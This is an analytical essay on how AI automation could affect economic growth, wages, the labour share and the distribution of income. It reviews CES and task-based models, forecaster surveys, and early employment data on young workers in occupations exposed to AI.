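Y = (½·X₁^ρ + ½·X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Take a building firm that needs drawings and bricklaying. Agents increase its supply of drawings 1,000-fold, while the number of bricklayers stays the same.

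| Elasticity of substitution | Output rises by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 500 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | Just under 2 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 |

If drawings could fully replace brickwork, the firm would build 500 times as many houses. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it would build almost twice as many, but more drawings could never get it to double. Hanson's first model and Erdil and Besiroglu's cost threshold both use the Cobb–Douglas formula, which has an elasticity of exactly 1. This is why growth fell so little when Hanson left some jobs to people in his model.

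Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises his case. One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed because a few rubber seals were brittle, even though the rest of it worked. His best evidence is that average American incomes still grow at about 2% a year, as they have since 1870, although a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s.

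Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on the argument. If machines did some set of tasks without limit, and those tasks now account for a share v of spending, output would rise by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − v))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by 2% at σ = 0.5, and by less than 1% at Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3. They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work without limit, which they take to be half of what labour earns, or a third of the economy. Output would rise by 19% at σ = 0.3 (their draft rounds this down to 18%), rise by 50% at σ = 0.5, and more than triple at σ = 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured directly for AI.

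They also estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Past growth came mostly from giving machines more tasks. If American business had automated nothing further after 1950, but its existing machines had improved just as fast, its productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023.

Their measure of automation is weak, and they call it "heroic" themselves. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in each sector and estimate what share was automated in each period. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the machines' advantage in American business could be as small as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6.

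Jones and Tonetti then run the model forward with research automated as well. In one simulation, AI continues the past pattern of automation, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be at a steady 2% growth. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a talk in May 2026, Jones gave higher growth figures for the fast case, 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. He and Tonetti had warned in the March draft that their numbers might change.

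The slow simulation is closer to ever-accelerating growth than its results suggest. The feedback from automation to ideas and back is 95% of the strength needed, so the growth rate climbs towards 19% a year over a very long time. The 19% figure also assumes that the human population grows by 1% a year forever. If it grew by 0.5%, the rate the World Bank projects for people of working age, long-run growth would be 9.5% a year, and if the population stayed constant, growth would eventually stop.

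The two camps hardly disagree about ideas. Jones and Tonetti use one third for the ratio that Erdil and Besiroglu call λ/φ, a value taken from the same study by Bloom and colleagues. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap to how seriously economists take weak links.

### How much partial automation is worth

Jones and Tonetti's 19% figure omits an important gain because it assumes that accountants and programmers do no other work once AI takes over all cognitive work. Erdil and Besiroglu instead assume that people and equipment move to the remaining tasks. In that case, if people's tasks shrink to a fraction f of the total and machines do the rest without limit, output rises by a factor of f^(−1/(1−σ)).

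| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everybody moves | σ = 0.5, everybody moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 7.2 | 16 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 27 | 100 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 72 | 400 |

If people can move between tasks, the 19% becomes 78%, even at Jones and Tonetti's own elasticity. Their simulations do let people move, but commentators quote the simpler calculation, which doesn't. A sevenfold rise in output from automating three quarters of all tasks would mean 30% growth a year if it happened over seven and a half years. Growth would fall back afterwards, but people living through those years would hardly notice the difference between this one-off rise and lasting growth at that rate.

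The real gain would be smaller than the table suggests, partly because programmers can't become electricians in a month, and some never will. Unlimited AI labor is also a strong assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. Even measured in hours worked, the frontier agents running on the chips shipped through 2027 wouldn't supply nine times the work of America's knowledge workers alone.

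The other reply to the bottleneck argument is that bottlenecks increase the incentive to automate. As drawings become nearly free, builders compete for bricklayers, bricklayers' pay rises, and a bricklaying machine that nobody would have financed before becomes a good investment. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if machines took over tasks at a constant pace, growth would start slowly and become extremely fast at the end, because the last tasks are the most valuable to automate. The same incentive makes growth accelerate in Jones and Tonetti's model. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that nearly all the weak links have to be removed before growth speeds up much.

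What remains in dispute is the pace. In Jones and Tonetti's model, as long as labour's share of income holds steady, growth in income per person is roughly

0.5% + x ÷ (1 − σ)

Here x is how fast the share of tasks left to people shrinks each year, and 0.5% is how fast people improve. The slow simulation starts with x at 1.7%, so that share halves about every 40 years. In the fast one, x is 4% and the share halves every 17 years. For growth to reach 30%, it would have to halve about every four years. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows for, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

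Freelance digital work has been changing much faster than that. On the Remote Labor Index, the share of projects on which people still beat the best agent has been halving about every year and a half. But about half of all wages go to jobs that need someone on site, and robots took over very little of that work in 2026. If agents took over all cognitive work over ten years and robots made no progress, the 78% gain would add about 6% a year to output for a decade, with no further gain after that. This is probably the most that agents without bodies could raise output at σ = 0.3, and it assumes that displaced office workers can do useful work elsewhere.

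The remaining difficulty is choosing the right value of σ. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of between 0.45 and 0.87 for capital and labour in the American economy, and think that values below a third, which would block very large gains, may be implausible. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 is just below a third. But the estimates Erdil and Besiroglu cite measure substitution between capital and labour rather than between tasks. When wages rise, firms give more tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. The elasticity between tasks should therefore be lower than the published figures, though it's hard to say by how much.

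### Land, energy and permission

Some inputs stay scarce even if machines can do every task. Nobody can manufacture land, and a new mine or power station takes years to build. Under the condition λ/φ + β > 1, growth no longer accelerates if production depends so heavily on land and similar inputs that doubling everything else raises output by less than 60% (2^0.68 ≈ 1.6). Most estimates of this increase for today's economies are far above 60%, but they come from a time when land was cheap relative to labour. If other inputs are poor substitutes for land, land would become more of a constraint as everything else became abundant.

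Like Shulman, Erdil and Besiroglu find that energy use could grow about a thousandfold. People have also built on only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. From these figures, they conclude that output could grow a hundredfold without any improvement in how efficiently land and energy are used. At 30% growth a year, that would take about 18 years. So land and energy would eventually end explosive growth but wouldn't prevent it from starting.

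They also make a cruder argument from history. Growth has become about 30 times faster since the first farmers, and one new obstacle appeared in that time, when population stopped rising with output. From that record, they estimate a 40% or so chance that another obstacle will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. After considering land, energy and delays in building up capital, they lower the estimate to "unlikely", which they define as between 10% and 33%.

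Erdil and Besiroglu put regulation in the same range. They cite Britain, which tried between the 1780s and the 1840s to keep its industrial lead by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machinery. Smugglers got the workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and Parliament gave up. They think controls on AI, like those on nuclear weapons, would slow its spread without stopping it, because any country that held back would fall behind in both wealth and arms.

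The example is weaker than it looks because Britain was trying to stop other countries from using machines that it welcomed at home, while the rules that would slow AI most are domestic. Laws that require a human judge in every courtroom or a doctor's signature on every prescription create bottleneck tasks. Other countries' growth might eventually make such laws unpopular, but people have put up with expensive building rules for decades.

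### Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, estimates what a society would give up by never letting AI work independently. In one scenario, Tool World, AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In the other, Agent World, AI can replace both, and its owners can copy it as needed. Sytsma ran a growth model that includes ideas many times for both worlds, covering 2025 to 2045. Each run drew uncertain values, such as the cost of an agent, at random.

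Agent World's annual growth was 3.8 percentage points higher on average, and 2.6 points higher in the median run. By 2045 its output was about 3.6 times as large. Over twenty years, an extra 3.8 points a year would make an economy only about 2.1 times as large, and an extra 2.6 points about 1.7 times, so much of the difference probably comes from runs in which growth took off. Some of those runs left Agent World several orders of magnitude richer.

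The two inputs that mattered most were how many agents a given amount of compute could support and how much the economy invested in compute, which correspond to c̄ and the saving rate. Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of runs, because the agents were inefficient and short of chips. When AI made up 90% or more of the research workforce, Agent World was growing at least 25 percentage points faster by 2045. Its growth advantage was much smaller when only half the research workforce was automated, as weak links would lead us to expect.

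Sytsma acknowledges that the direction of the result follows from the definitions, since human population growth limits Tool World but not Agent World. The size of the gap is more useful, though the estimate rests on the generous assumptions that Agent World's AI is safe and that the change costs nothing. To make up for the lost output, Tool World would need other advantages, such as greater safety or stability, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP.

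### What the forecasters expect

Most economists expect much slower growth than this. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares the forecasts of academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the general public. The median forecast in every group is that American output will grow by 2.5% a year, compared with 1.7% in official and private long-run forecasts.

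The survey also describes a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave it a 14% chance, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. If it happened, they would still expect growth of only 3.5% by mid-century, which would make the economy of 2050 a quarter larger than in their main forecast. The AI experts expect higher growth in this scenario, but still well below 10%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

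| Forecast or model | What it assumes | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Machines can do all jobs and computer prices keep falling | 45% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI can do most or all tasks | 30% or more at some point this century, about as likely as not |
| Bayesian Investor | Automation comes early | At least 30% by 2040 |
| Jones, fast case | All machines improve like computers | 7.3% in 2030, 13% in 2040 |
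| Sytsma, Agent World | Safe AI can replace workers and researchers | 4–6% on average to 2045 |
| AI experts | Rapid scenario | 3.7% in 2030, 5.3% in 2050 |
| Economists | Rapid scenario | 3.3% in 2030, 3.5% in 2050 |
| Jones, slow case | Past pattern of automation continues | Rising slowly from 2% to about 3% |
| Median of every group surveyed | No scenario specified | 2.5% |

These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because when σ is low, automating many tasks raises output far less than automating all of them. The economists' 3.5% still looks too low for the scenario they were given. If AI surpassed people at many physical tasks as well as cognitive ones, and took over half of all tasks by 2050, the formula with movement gives a 2.7-fold rise in output at σ = 0.3. Spread over 24 years, that is about 4% a year before any ordinary growth. Total growth would be as low as 3.5% only if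 firms were very slow to use machines that were already better than their staff. That assumption isn't absurd, since electricity took about forty years to change American factories.

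## Wages and the share of income that goes to people

Wages don't necessarily rise when the economy grows. By the usual count, about 60% of national income goes to workers as pay, which is called the labour share, and the rest goes to the owners of capital and land. The labour share has stayed near that level through two centuries of automation, so wages have risen roughly in step with output. With AI workers, wages could stop keeping pace with output. They might rise while the labour share fell towards zero, or both might fall.

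### Two forces on a wage

AI workers lower wages by competing with people for the tasks that both can do. They also raise wages by making the results of those tasks plentiful, which leaves the tasks only people can do in short supply. Which effect is larger depends on how many tasks AI workers can do and how many AI workers there are.

A toy economy whose only inputs are people and AI workers shows the pattern. An AI worker is as good as a person at any task machines can do and cannot do the others. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so doing a lot of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another. Everyone moves to wherever the pay is best, and the wage before AI is 1.

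| Tasks machines can do | Wage, 4 AI workers per person | Wage, 100 AI workers per person | Labour share, 100 AI workers per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 99% |
| 80% | 1 | 19 | 86% |
| 90% | 1 | 31 | 55% |
| 95% | 1 | 19 | 22% |
| 99% or more | 1 | 1 | 1% |

Wages rise for a long time and then drop back to where they started. With four AI workers per person, wages are back at their starting level while people still have a fifth of all tasks to themselves. At that point people also make up a fifth of the workforce, so they are no scarcer than AI workers relative to the tasks they do, and one more person adds no more output than one more AI worker.

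Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. He summarises four scenarios from a model he built with Donghyun Suh:

- Some tasks always stay out of reach of machines, and the rest fall to them slowly. Output grows about 2% a year and wages rise with it.
- Machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Output ends up growing 18% a year.
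- Machines can do everything within five years. The collapse in wages starts in year three.
- Machines take over a large block of work quickly, such as all cognitive work, but some tasks remain out of reach. Wages collapse, then recover as capital accumulates and people become scarce again.

The toy economy reproduces the recovery in the last scenario. If machines can do 80% of tasks and the number of AI workers per person rises from four to 100, the wage goes from 1 to 19. So no one could tell from a fall in wages alone whether it was permanent.

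The toy economy assumes that every displaced worker can change jobs immediately, so it doesn't show that in practice the two forces affect different people. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme scenario in which American output is 32% higher by 2030 than it would be without AI. Wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while all other wages grow faster than they would have. In the modest scenario, both differences are small.

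### Restrepo's model

The most complete account of where wages end up comes from Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, given enough compute, and that the amount of compute keeps growing without limit. The amount of any task that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

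L is the human labour and Q the compute spent on the task, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. This α is not the exponent in the Cobb–Douglas formula. For physical work, Q also includes the energy that machines use. Restrepo gives tasks that need a human touch a high α, reasoning that enough compute could make up for the missing human. He asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a superhuman medical team because it wasn't human.

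He then divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if output can't grow forever unless either the amount of that work or its value also grows forever. He lists food production, energy production, science and logistics as likely examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning that the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. He suggests crafts, hospitality, judicial work and possibly academic economics as examples.

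All bottleneck work ends up automated. If people kept one bottleneck task to themselves, its value would rise as compute expanded everything else, until it became worthwhile to move compute into that task, however high its α. Supplementary work can avoid automation because its value never has to rise that far.

Once compute does some of every bottleneck task, it also sets the value of people's time. Say that replacing a designer for an hour takes one unit of compute and replacing a bricklayer takes ten. An hour of bricklaying by a person then frees ten units of compute for use elsewhere. Ten designers and ten bricklayers are worth 10 + 100 = 110 units, and the economy behaves as if it had 110 more units of compute than its chips supply. With constant returns to scale, output is proportional to this pool:

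Y = A·(Q + α₁H₁ + α₂H₂ + …)

Here Q is all the compute in the economy, H₁ is the number of people with the first skill, α₁ is the compute needed to replace one of them at the task where they save the most compute, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Supplementary work done only by people adds a term that doesn't grow. In Restrepo's economy, labour is added to compute, so more compute doesn't make each worker more productive, as it would in a Cobb–Douglas economy, where labour multiplies the other inputs.

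The wage for a skill is therefore A·α, the value of the compute that would replace it. People in supplementary jobs earn less than that, since otherwise compute would replace them too. If the chips supply 110 units, designers and bricklayers earn half of all income, but if the chips supply 11,000, the same wages are only 1% of income. The labour share tends to zero because total income keeps growing while wages stay the same.

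Comparing the computing power of brains and chips gives a rough idea of how soon this could matter, though the comparison applies only once AI can do the work. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, the world's 5.3 billion people of working age supply about 5 × 10^24. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 supply about 2 × 10^22 at peak speed, less than half a percent as much. If the chips' total computing power doubled every year, it would match people's in about eight years, and ten years after that people would supply 0.1% of the total. Assuming 10^18 operations a second for a brain, the top of Restrepo's range, delays both dates by ten years.

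Restrepo also proves that total wages can't end up lower than they were before AI. If a representative group of workers left for a zone without AI and worked as people used to, then with constant returns they would produce as much per head as before. If the AI economy paid them less than that in total, their leaving would raise total output, which can't happen in an economy that already uses everyone efficiently.

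Restrepo's proof needs two assumptions that his discussants question. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that labour and compute aren't the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would still need land and rare earths, and it would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo concedes this but replies that wages and land rents combined would still rise, which doesn't guarantee a gain for workers who own no land.

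Their other objection seems more serious to me. Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation by compute, and workers today are already past that point. In the toy economy with 100 AI workers per person, the wage ends at 1, the same as before AI, so the theorem holds. But workers who had got used to a wage of 31 would lose 97% of it.

The path wages take depends on what holds automation back. If the obstacle is a shortage of compute, Restrepo finds that total wages rise smoothly, though wages for particular skills dip temporarily as machines take over some of their tasks. If the obstacle is not knowing how to automate a task, wages change abruptly. The last people able to do a bottleneck task earn a large premium, which they lose as soon as the task is automated. Both obstacles existed in 2026. Chips were scarce, but agents failed at whole jobs mostly because they did them badly, which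 more chips wouldn't have fixed.

### A wage ceiling in dollars

Restrepo's wage formula already gives a wage ceiling for any job that an agent can do completely, equal to the price of an agent-hour times the number of agent-hours needed to replace an hour of human work. *Humans Just Became Cheaper Than Software*, a blog post reporting data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gives about $80 an hour for the median company, with a range of $4 to $7,000. The source is weak, but $80 falls within the $9 to $100 that current prices for frontier models imply.

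Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour and an AI agent costs $80 an hour. If the agent takes an hour to do an hour of her work, replacing her costs $80 and her job is safe. If it takes 15 minutes, replacing her costs $20, and her employer will keep her at $30 only if she does something the agent can't. For OpenAI's researchers, whose survey answers implied about 8.5 agent-hours for each human hour, the ceiling on wages would be $680 an hour.

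These ceilings are dropping quickly. If the price of a fixed level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, the $80 agent-hour will cost about $6 after one year, below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

In Restrepo's model, a fall in wages like this has to stop. Once AI can do everything, an AI worker always has other useful work, and its owner won't rent it out for less than it could earn doing that. The price of replacing an average worker therefore settles no lower than the average wage before AI. But agents in 2026 could do only some kinds of work, so the price of that work could fall a long way while other work, such as bricklaying, stayed expensive. A bookkeeper may have to change to a job like bricklaying before her pay recovers.

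### Comparative advantage and its limits

Many economists make a more hopeful argument, which goes back to David Ricardo's theory of trade. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, grants that AI may become better than people at everything. He compares AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still hires one, because typing would take time away from deals. People have a comparative advantage in whatever they are least bad at.

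In Smith's example, a block of compute could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor could produce $200. If the same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, using it for medicine would waste $1,000. So the human doctor keeps her patients, even though the AI could produce five times as much value per hour. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* makes the same argument on the grounds that people are limited by time and AI by compute.

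The example depends on compute being worth $2,000 an hour in other uses. Suppose that five human appointments do as much good as one with the AI, as the figures suggest, and that more chips lower that value to $100 an hour. An AI appointment then costs $100, so the human doctor can't charge more than $20 for hers. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine, but it is worth only a tenth of what it was.

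Smith replies that compute won't lose its value that way. More AI makes society richer, richer people want more things, and the best uses of AI become more valuable, so there is always something better for the compute to do. Rental prices give him some support. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted in June 2026 that an H100 cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though far better chips had since come out. But the price of an AI appointment, not the rent of a chip, limits what the doctor can charge. If better software lets one chip handle ten times as many appointments, that price can fall by a factor of nearly ten even as the chip's rent rises.

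Restrepo explains the flaw in the trade analogy. In Ricardo's theory, one country can specialise while the other makes both goods. This happens when the other country is much larger, and its costs then set the goods' relative price, which the small country has to accept. If AI is the large country, people can sell it their labour only for the price of the compute that labour saves. The human workforce hardly grew in a year when, by Epoch AI's estimate, the capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

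Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that people can find work at some wage, but not how high that wage will be. Korinek points out that horses still have a comparative advantage over engines in something, but that this did little for the demand for horses. Smith mostly agrees on this point. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had called good jobs possible, not certain, and that they depend on limits that apply to AI but not to people. Compute is one such limit. People also need energy and land, so he now favours laws that stop data centres from taking too much of either.

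### Could wages fall below the cost of living?

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts the chance of this at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He means wages only, since people could live on other income. His argument starts from the Cobb–Douglas formula, in which the wage is proportional to

A·K^b ÷ L^(1−a)

where a and b are the exponents on labour and capital. If a is 0.7 and AI workers multiply the labour supply by ten while factories, roads and offices stay as they are, the wage halves. Barnett thinks this could happen quickly, since chip factories can double the world's compute in far less time than anyone can double a railway network. AI would also improve technology and help build the railways, so he considers rising wages plausible for many years.

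His long-run argument is about land and energy, which investment can't multiply. Technology can offset their scarcity for a while, but not forever. Even at 1% growth a year, productivity after 30,000 years would be about 10^129 times as high, a multiple larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, additional AI workers share the same land, and wages fall towards the minimum cost of keeping a worker going. For AI workers that minimum depends on the price of electricity, and it could be lower than the minimum for human workers, which used to depend on the price of food.

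Barnett's assumptions do imply that wages fall, but in the Cobb–Douglas version of the argument they fall surprisingly slowly. If land has an exponent of 0.05, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital lowers the wage by only 29%, and a 41% improvement in technology would offset that. To cut a wage by a factor of 60, roughly from an American salary to bare survival, labour and capital would have to grow by a factor of about 10^35. A crash within decades would require stronger assumptions, such as that buildings and machines lag far behind the number of AI workers, or that other inputs are poor substitutes for land. The lag in buildings and machines seems more likely to me within Barnett's 20 years, and it would also be easier to reverse.

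### If some physical work never automates

Restrepo's labour share goes to zero because every bottleneck has a finite α. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes that one assumption. Moravec's paradox is the observation that movement and perception, which people find easy, are harder for computers than logic and mathematics. Bara supposes that machines can never do some essential physical task, and writes output as

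Y = A·C^(1−β)·P^β

where C is cognitive work, which compute can expand without limit, and P is physical work, which depends on people. Their share of income then stays at β forever. If physical work has an exponent of 0.5, people receive half of everything, and since output keeps growing, so do their wages.

The fixed labour share is specific to the Cobb–Douglas formula. With an elasticity of substitution below 1, the share going to workers such as plumbers would rise towards 100% as cognitive work became abundant. In the toy economy, people who did a fifth of the tasks earned 86% of income. With an elasticity above 1, their share would fall towards zero. Bara mentions that the share need not be constant in these cases, but the range of possible shares is wider than his headline result suggests.

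Bara also works through an example in which cognitive work is automated after about 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The second figure rests on a unit error. It assumes that all the world's AI chips can perform 10^22 operations a year, but they can perform about that many every second, or 3 × 10^29 a year. With that corrected and his other assumptions unchanged, physical work is automated after about six years. His example also has only 500,000 workers. Using the world's whole working-age population as well would raise the figure to about 52 years at his growth rate for compute, or 15 if compute doubled every year. These estimates cover only the computing, and someone would still have to build the robots.

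Checking what AI workers produce might also remain a human task. Catalini and colleagues respond directly to Restrepo, arguing that if nobody verifies this output, some of what gets measured is counterfeit and reduces the capital stock. People who can verify it would then be the bottleneck, and could charge for checking until machines take it over.

Automation may also come slowly because it costs more than employing people. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of visual tasks that computers could already do, such as inspecting items. For many of these tasks, employing people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

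### Work that people want a person to do

Customers sometimes pay for the person as well as the result. Thompson and colleagues use sport as their example of work with no AI equivalent, since spectators pay to see the human struggle. Korinek adds therapy, childcare and religious services. He also lists jobs that last only because of habit, the law or distrust of machines, including those of doctors and lawyers who act as a "human veneer" and pass on what an AI has told them. He expects these jobs to disappear as people get used to the machines.

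Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, thinks the jobs in which people value having a human extend beyond performers and priests. In his interview with Patel, he describes a doctor whose paperwork and diagnoses are fully automated but who still explains the result to the patient in person. If patients will pay extra for that, the job survives even after most of its tasks are automated.

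Imas has some experimental evidence, in which people bid real money for an art print made by either a person or an AI. When there was only one copy, they valued the human's print much more highly. When they were told there would be 500 copies, bids for the human's print fell a lot and bids for the AI's didn't change. Imas takes this to mean that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. But this is one experiment with one kind of product, and he says economists have hardly any data on how much people would pay to keep a human in most services.

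Phil Trammell, in the same interview, expects such work to remain a small part of the economy. A Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that once machines made horses, yurts and yogurt very cheap, people would spend nearly all their money on singers. Instead, people found countless other things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. Patel adds that only humans want human baristas, so when the owner of a robot factory invests the profits in a second factory, none of that money goes to baristas.

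A small labour share could still support good wages. If output grew 20-fold and people spent a tenth of it on services from other people, total wages would more than triple, even though the labour share would fall from 60% to 10%. If human services took only 1% of spending, total wages would fall by two thirds. The 10% would be very hard to reach if owners reinvested most of their income, as the models of explosive growth require.

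### AI workers as immigrants

People often compare AI workers to a huge wave of immigrants. In 1980, about 125,000 Cubans arrived in Miami within a few months and increased its labour force by around 7%. The economist David Card found almost no effect on local wages, but George Borjas later found that wages fell steeply among men who hadn't finished high school. Measured by hours, the frontier agents that could run on the chips shipped through 2027 would add 3 to 14% to the world's working-age population, so the first wave would be proportionally similar in size.

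The comparison holds for labour supply. In the Cobb–Douglas formula, 7% more workers with the same capital lowers wages by 2%, and wages recover once employers have bought 7% more equipment. Borjas's result that newcomers do most harm to people who share their skills also carries over, and for AI agents those are people who work at a computer. But Miami had years to adjust to one wave. If the number of AI workers doubled every year, capital would also have to double every year to keep wages from falling, and wages would fall 19% in any year that capital didn't grow.

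The comparison between AI agents and immigrants fails on spending. An immigrant who earns $40,000 spends most of it nearby, on rent, groceries and haircuts, which creates work for the people she competes with. If an AI agent does the same work, the $40,000 goes to the companies that own the model, the chips and the power station. They also spend or invest it, so demand doesn't vanish, but more of the money goes to chips and less to local services such as haircuts.

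An AI agent can't start work until somebody has made its chips and built a data centre to house them, at a cost of perhaps $20,000 to $100,000 per agent. Immigrants also need homes, but they can share a flat and start work soon after they arrive. Building this capacity for AI employs people, but it also uses savings, steel and electricity that could have gone into better tools for human workers. Epoch AI reports that investment in AI data centres and their equipment reached 1.4% of American output in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share.

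An immigrant will refuse a wage she can't live on. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) tests how AI agents bid without such a floor in a simulated freelance market. The model with the largest market share won 93% of its bids, at an average of 55% of clients' budgets. When the platform published the winning prices, agents undercut one another, prices kept falling, and the agents spent less time training. Unlike a single immigrant, one agent could also take several jobs at once, so the agents with the best reputations took most of the work, particularly when all the jobs needed the same skill.

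### Who receives the income

If wages shrink as a share of income, the rest goes to the owners of scarce inputs, and which inputs are scarce changes over time. In 2026 much of it went to the makers of chips and memory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute at close to $40 billion a year, about three fifths of its annualised revenue of $65 billion, so even a company with one of the best models passed most of its revenue on to other companies. Korinek doubts that chips will stay so profitable, because factories can make more of them. The supply of land, energy and raw materials is harder to increase, so he expects their prices to rise relative to those of computers, robots and human labour. Patents and copyright could let developers keep some of the income by limiting the use of ideas that anyone could otherwise copy for free.

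Ownership of all these things is far more concentrated than the ability to work. Trammell and Patel's essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) argues that full automation would make inequality grow without end. Today, when the rich accumulate machines, each extra machine earns a little less and makes workers a little scarcer, which limits the gap. The essay argues that this limit disappears once machines can replace labour. If two equally rich families both earn 10% a year on their wealth, and one lets its wealth grow by 8% a year while the other lets it grow by 2%, the first will be about 17 times as rich as the second after 50 years. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) replies that the outcome depends on several things the essay does not separate, including how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax on capital.

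In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but most people to be much better off anyway, because wages are only one source of income. Their company works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in that conclusion. They are right about people whose pensions are invested in shares, but someone with no savings would depend on what other people decided to give.

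Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, explain that the main proposals differ in how much control they give people over capital. A universal basic income gives everyone cash, and universal basic services give them housing, food and care. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns the shares and pays out the dividends, while universal basic capital gives each citizen shares. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) examine how to raise the money, including taxes on robots, compute and tokens, and find that the best tax rate on autonomous AI depends on how much people value income now over income later. If output grew tenfold, a tax of 6% of output would replace every wage paid today. Trammell and Ho also ask a harder question, whether governments would keep paying once they no longer needed anyone's work, though rich countries already support many people who are too old or too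 ill to work.

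## What employment and productivity data show so far

Official statistics don't count AI agents as workers, but they do count what the agents produce if it is sold. If a country gained a million AI workers, its statisticians would record more output from the same hours of human work, which is a rise in labour productivity, or output per hour. In the Cobb–Douglas formula with α, the exponent on labour, at 0.7, adding AI workers equal to 1% of the human workforce raises output per hour by about 0.7%.

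Denain and colleagues estimated that OpenAI could have run 7 million digital workers in the autumn of 2025. If half of them had worked in the United States, they would have added about 2% to its workforce and 1.4% to its output. A gain of that size would be easy to miss in one year's figures, but it would become noticeable if it doubled every year.

Firms with AI workers are also likely to hire fewer people for the work agents can do, and to spend less on wages and more on compute. But better tools for human workers or a boom in data-centre building could cause some of the same changes.

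| If AI is mainly | Exposed occupations | Output per hour | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra workers | Firms hire fewer people | Rises most where firms use agents | Moves from wages to compute |
| Better tools | Staff numbers hold up, or grow if demand does | Rises most where people use AI | Wages hold up |
| An investment boom | Little change | Rises while the building lasts | Moves into chips and data centres |

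### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on hiring comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how much of their work a language model could do.

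Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of this age group in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment at the firms studied rose 6% overall and 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

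Firms made the change by hiring fewer young people. Exposed young workers left or lost their jobs less often after 2022, and the rate fell at least as much for them as for young workers in the least exposed occupations. Base pay hardly differed between the groups, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

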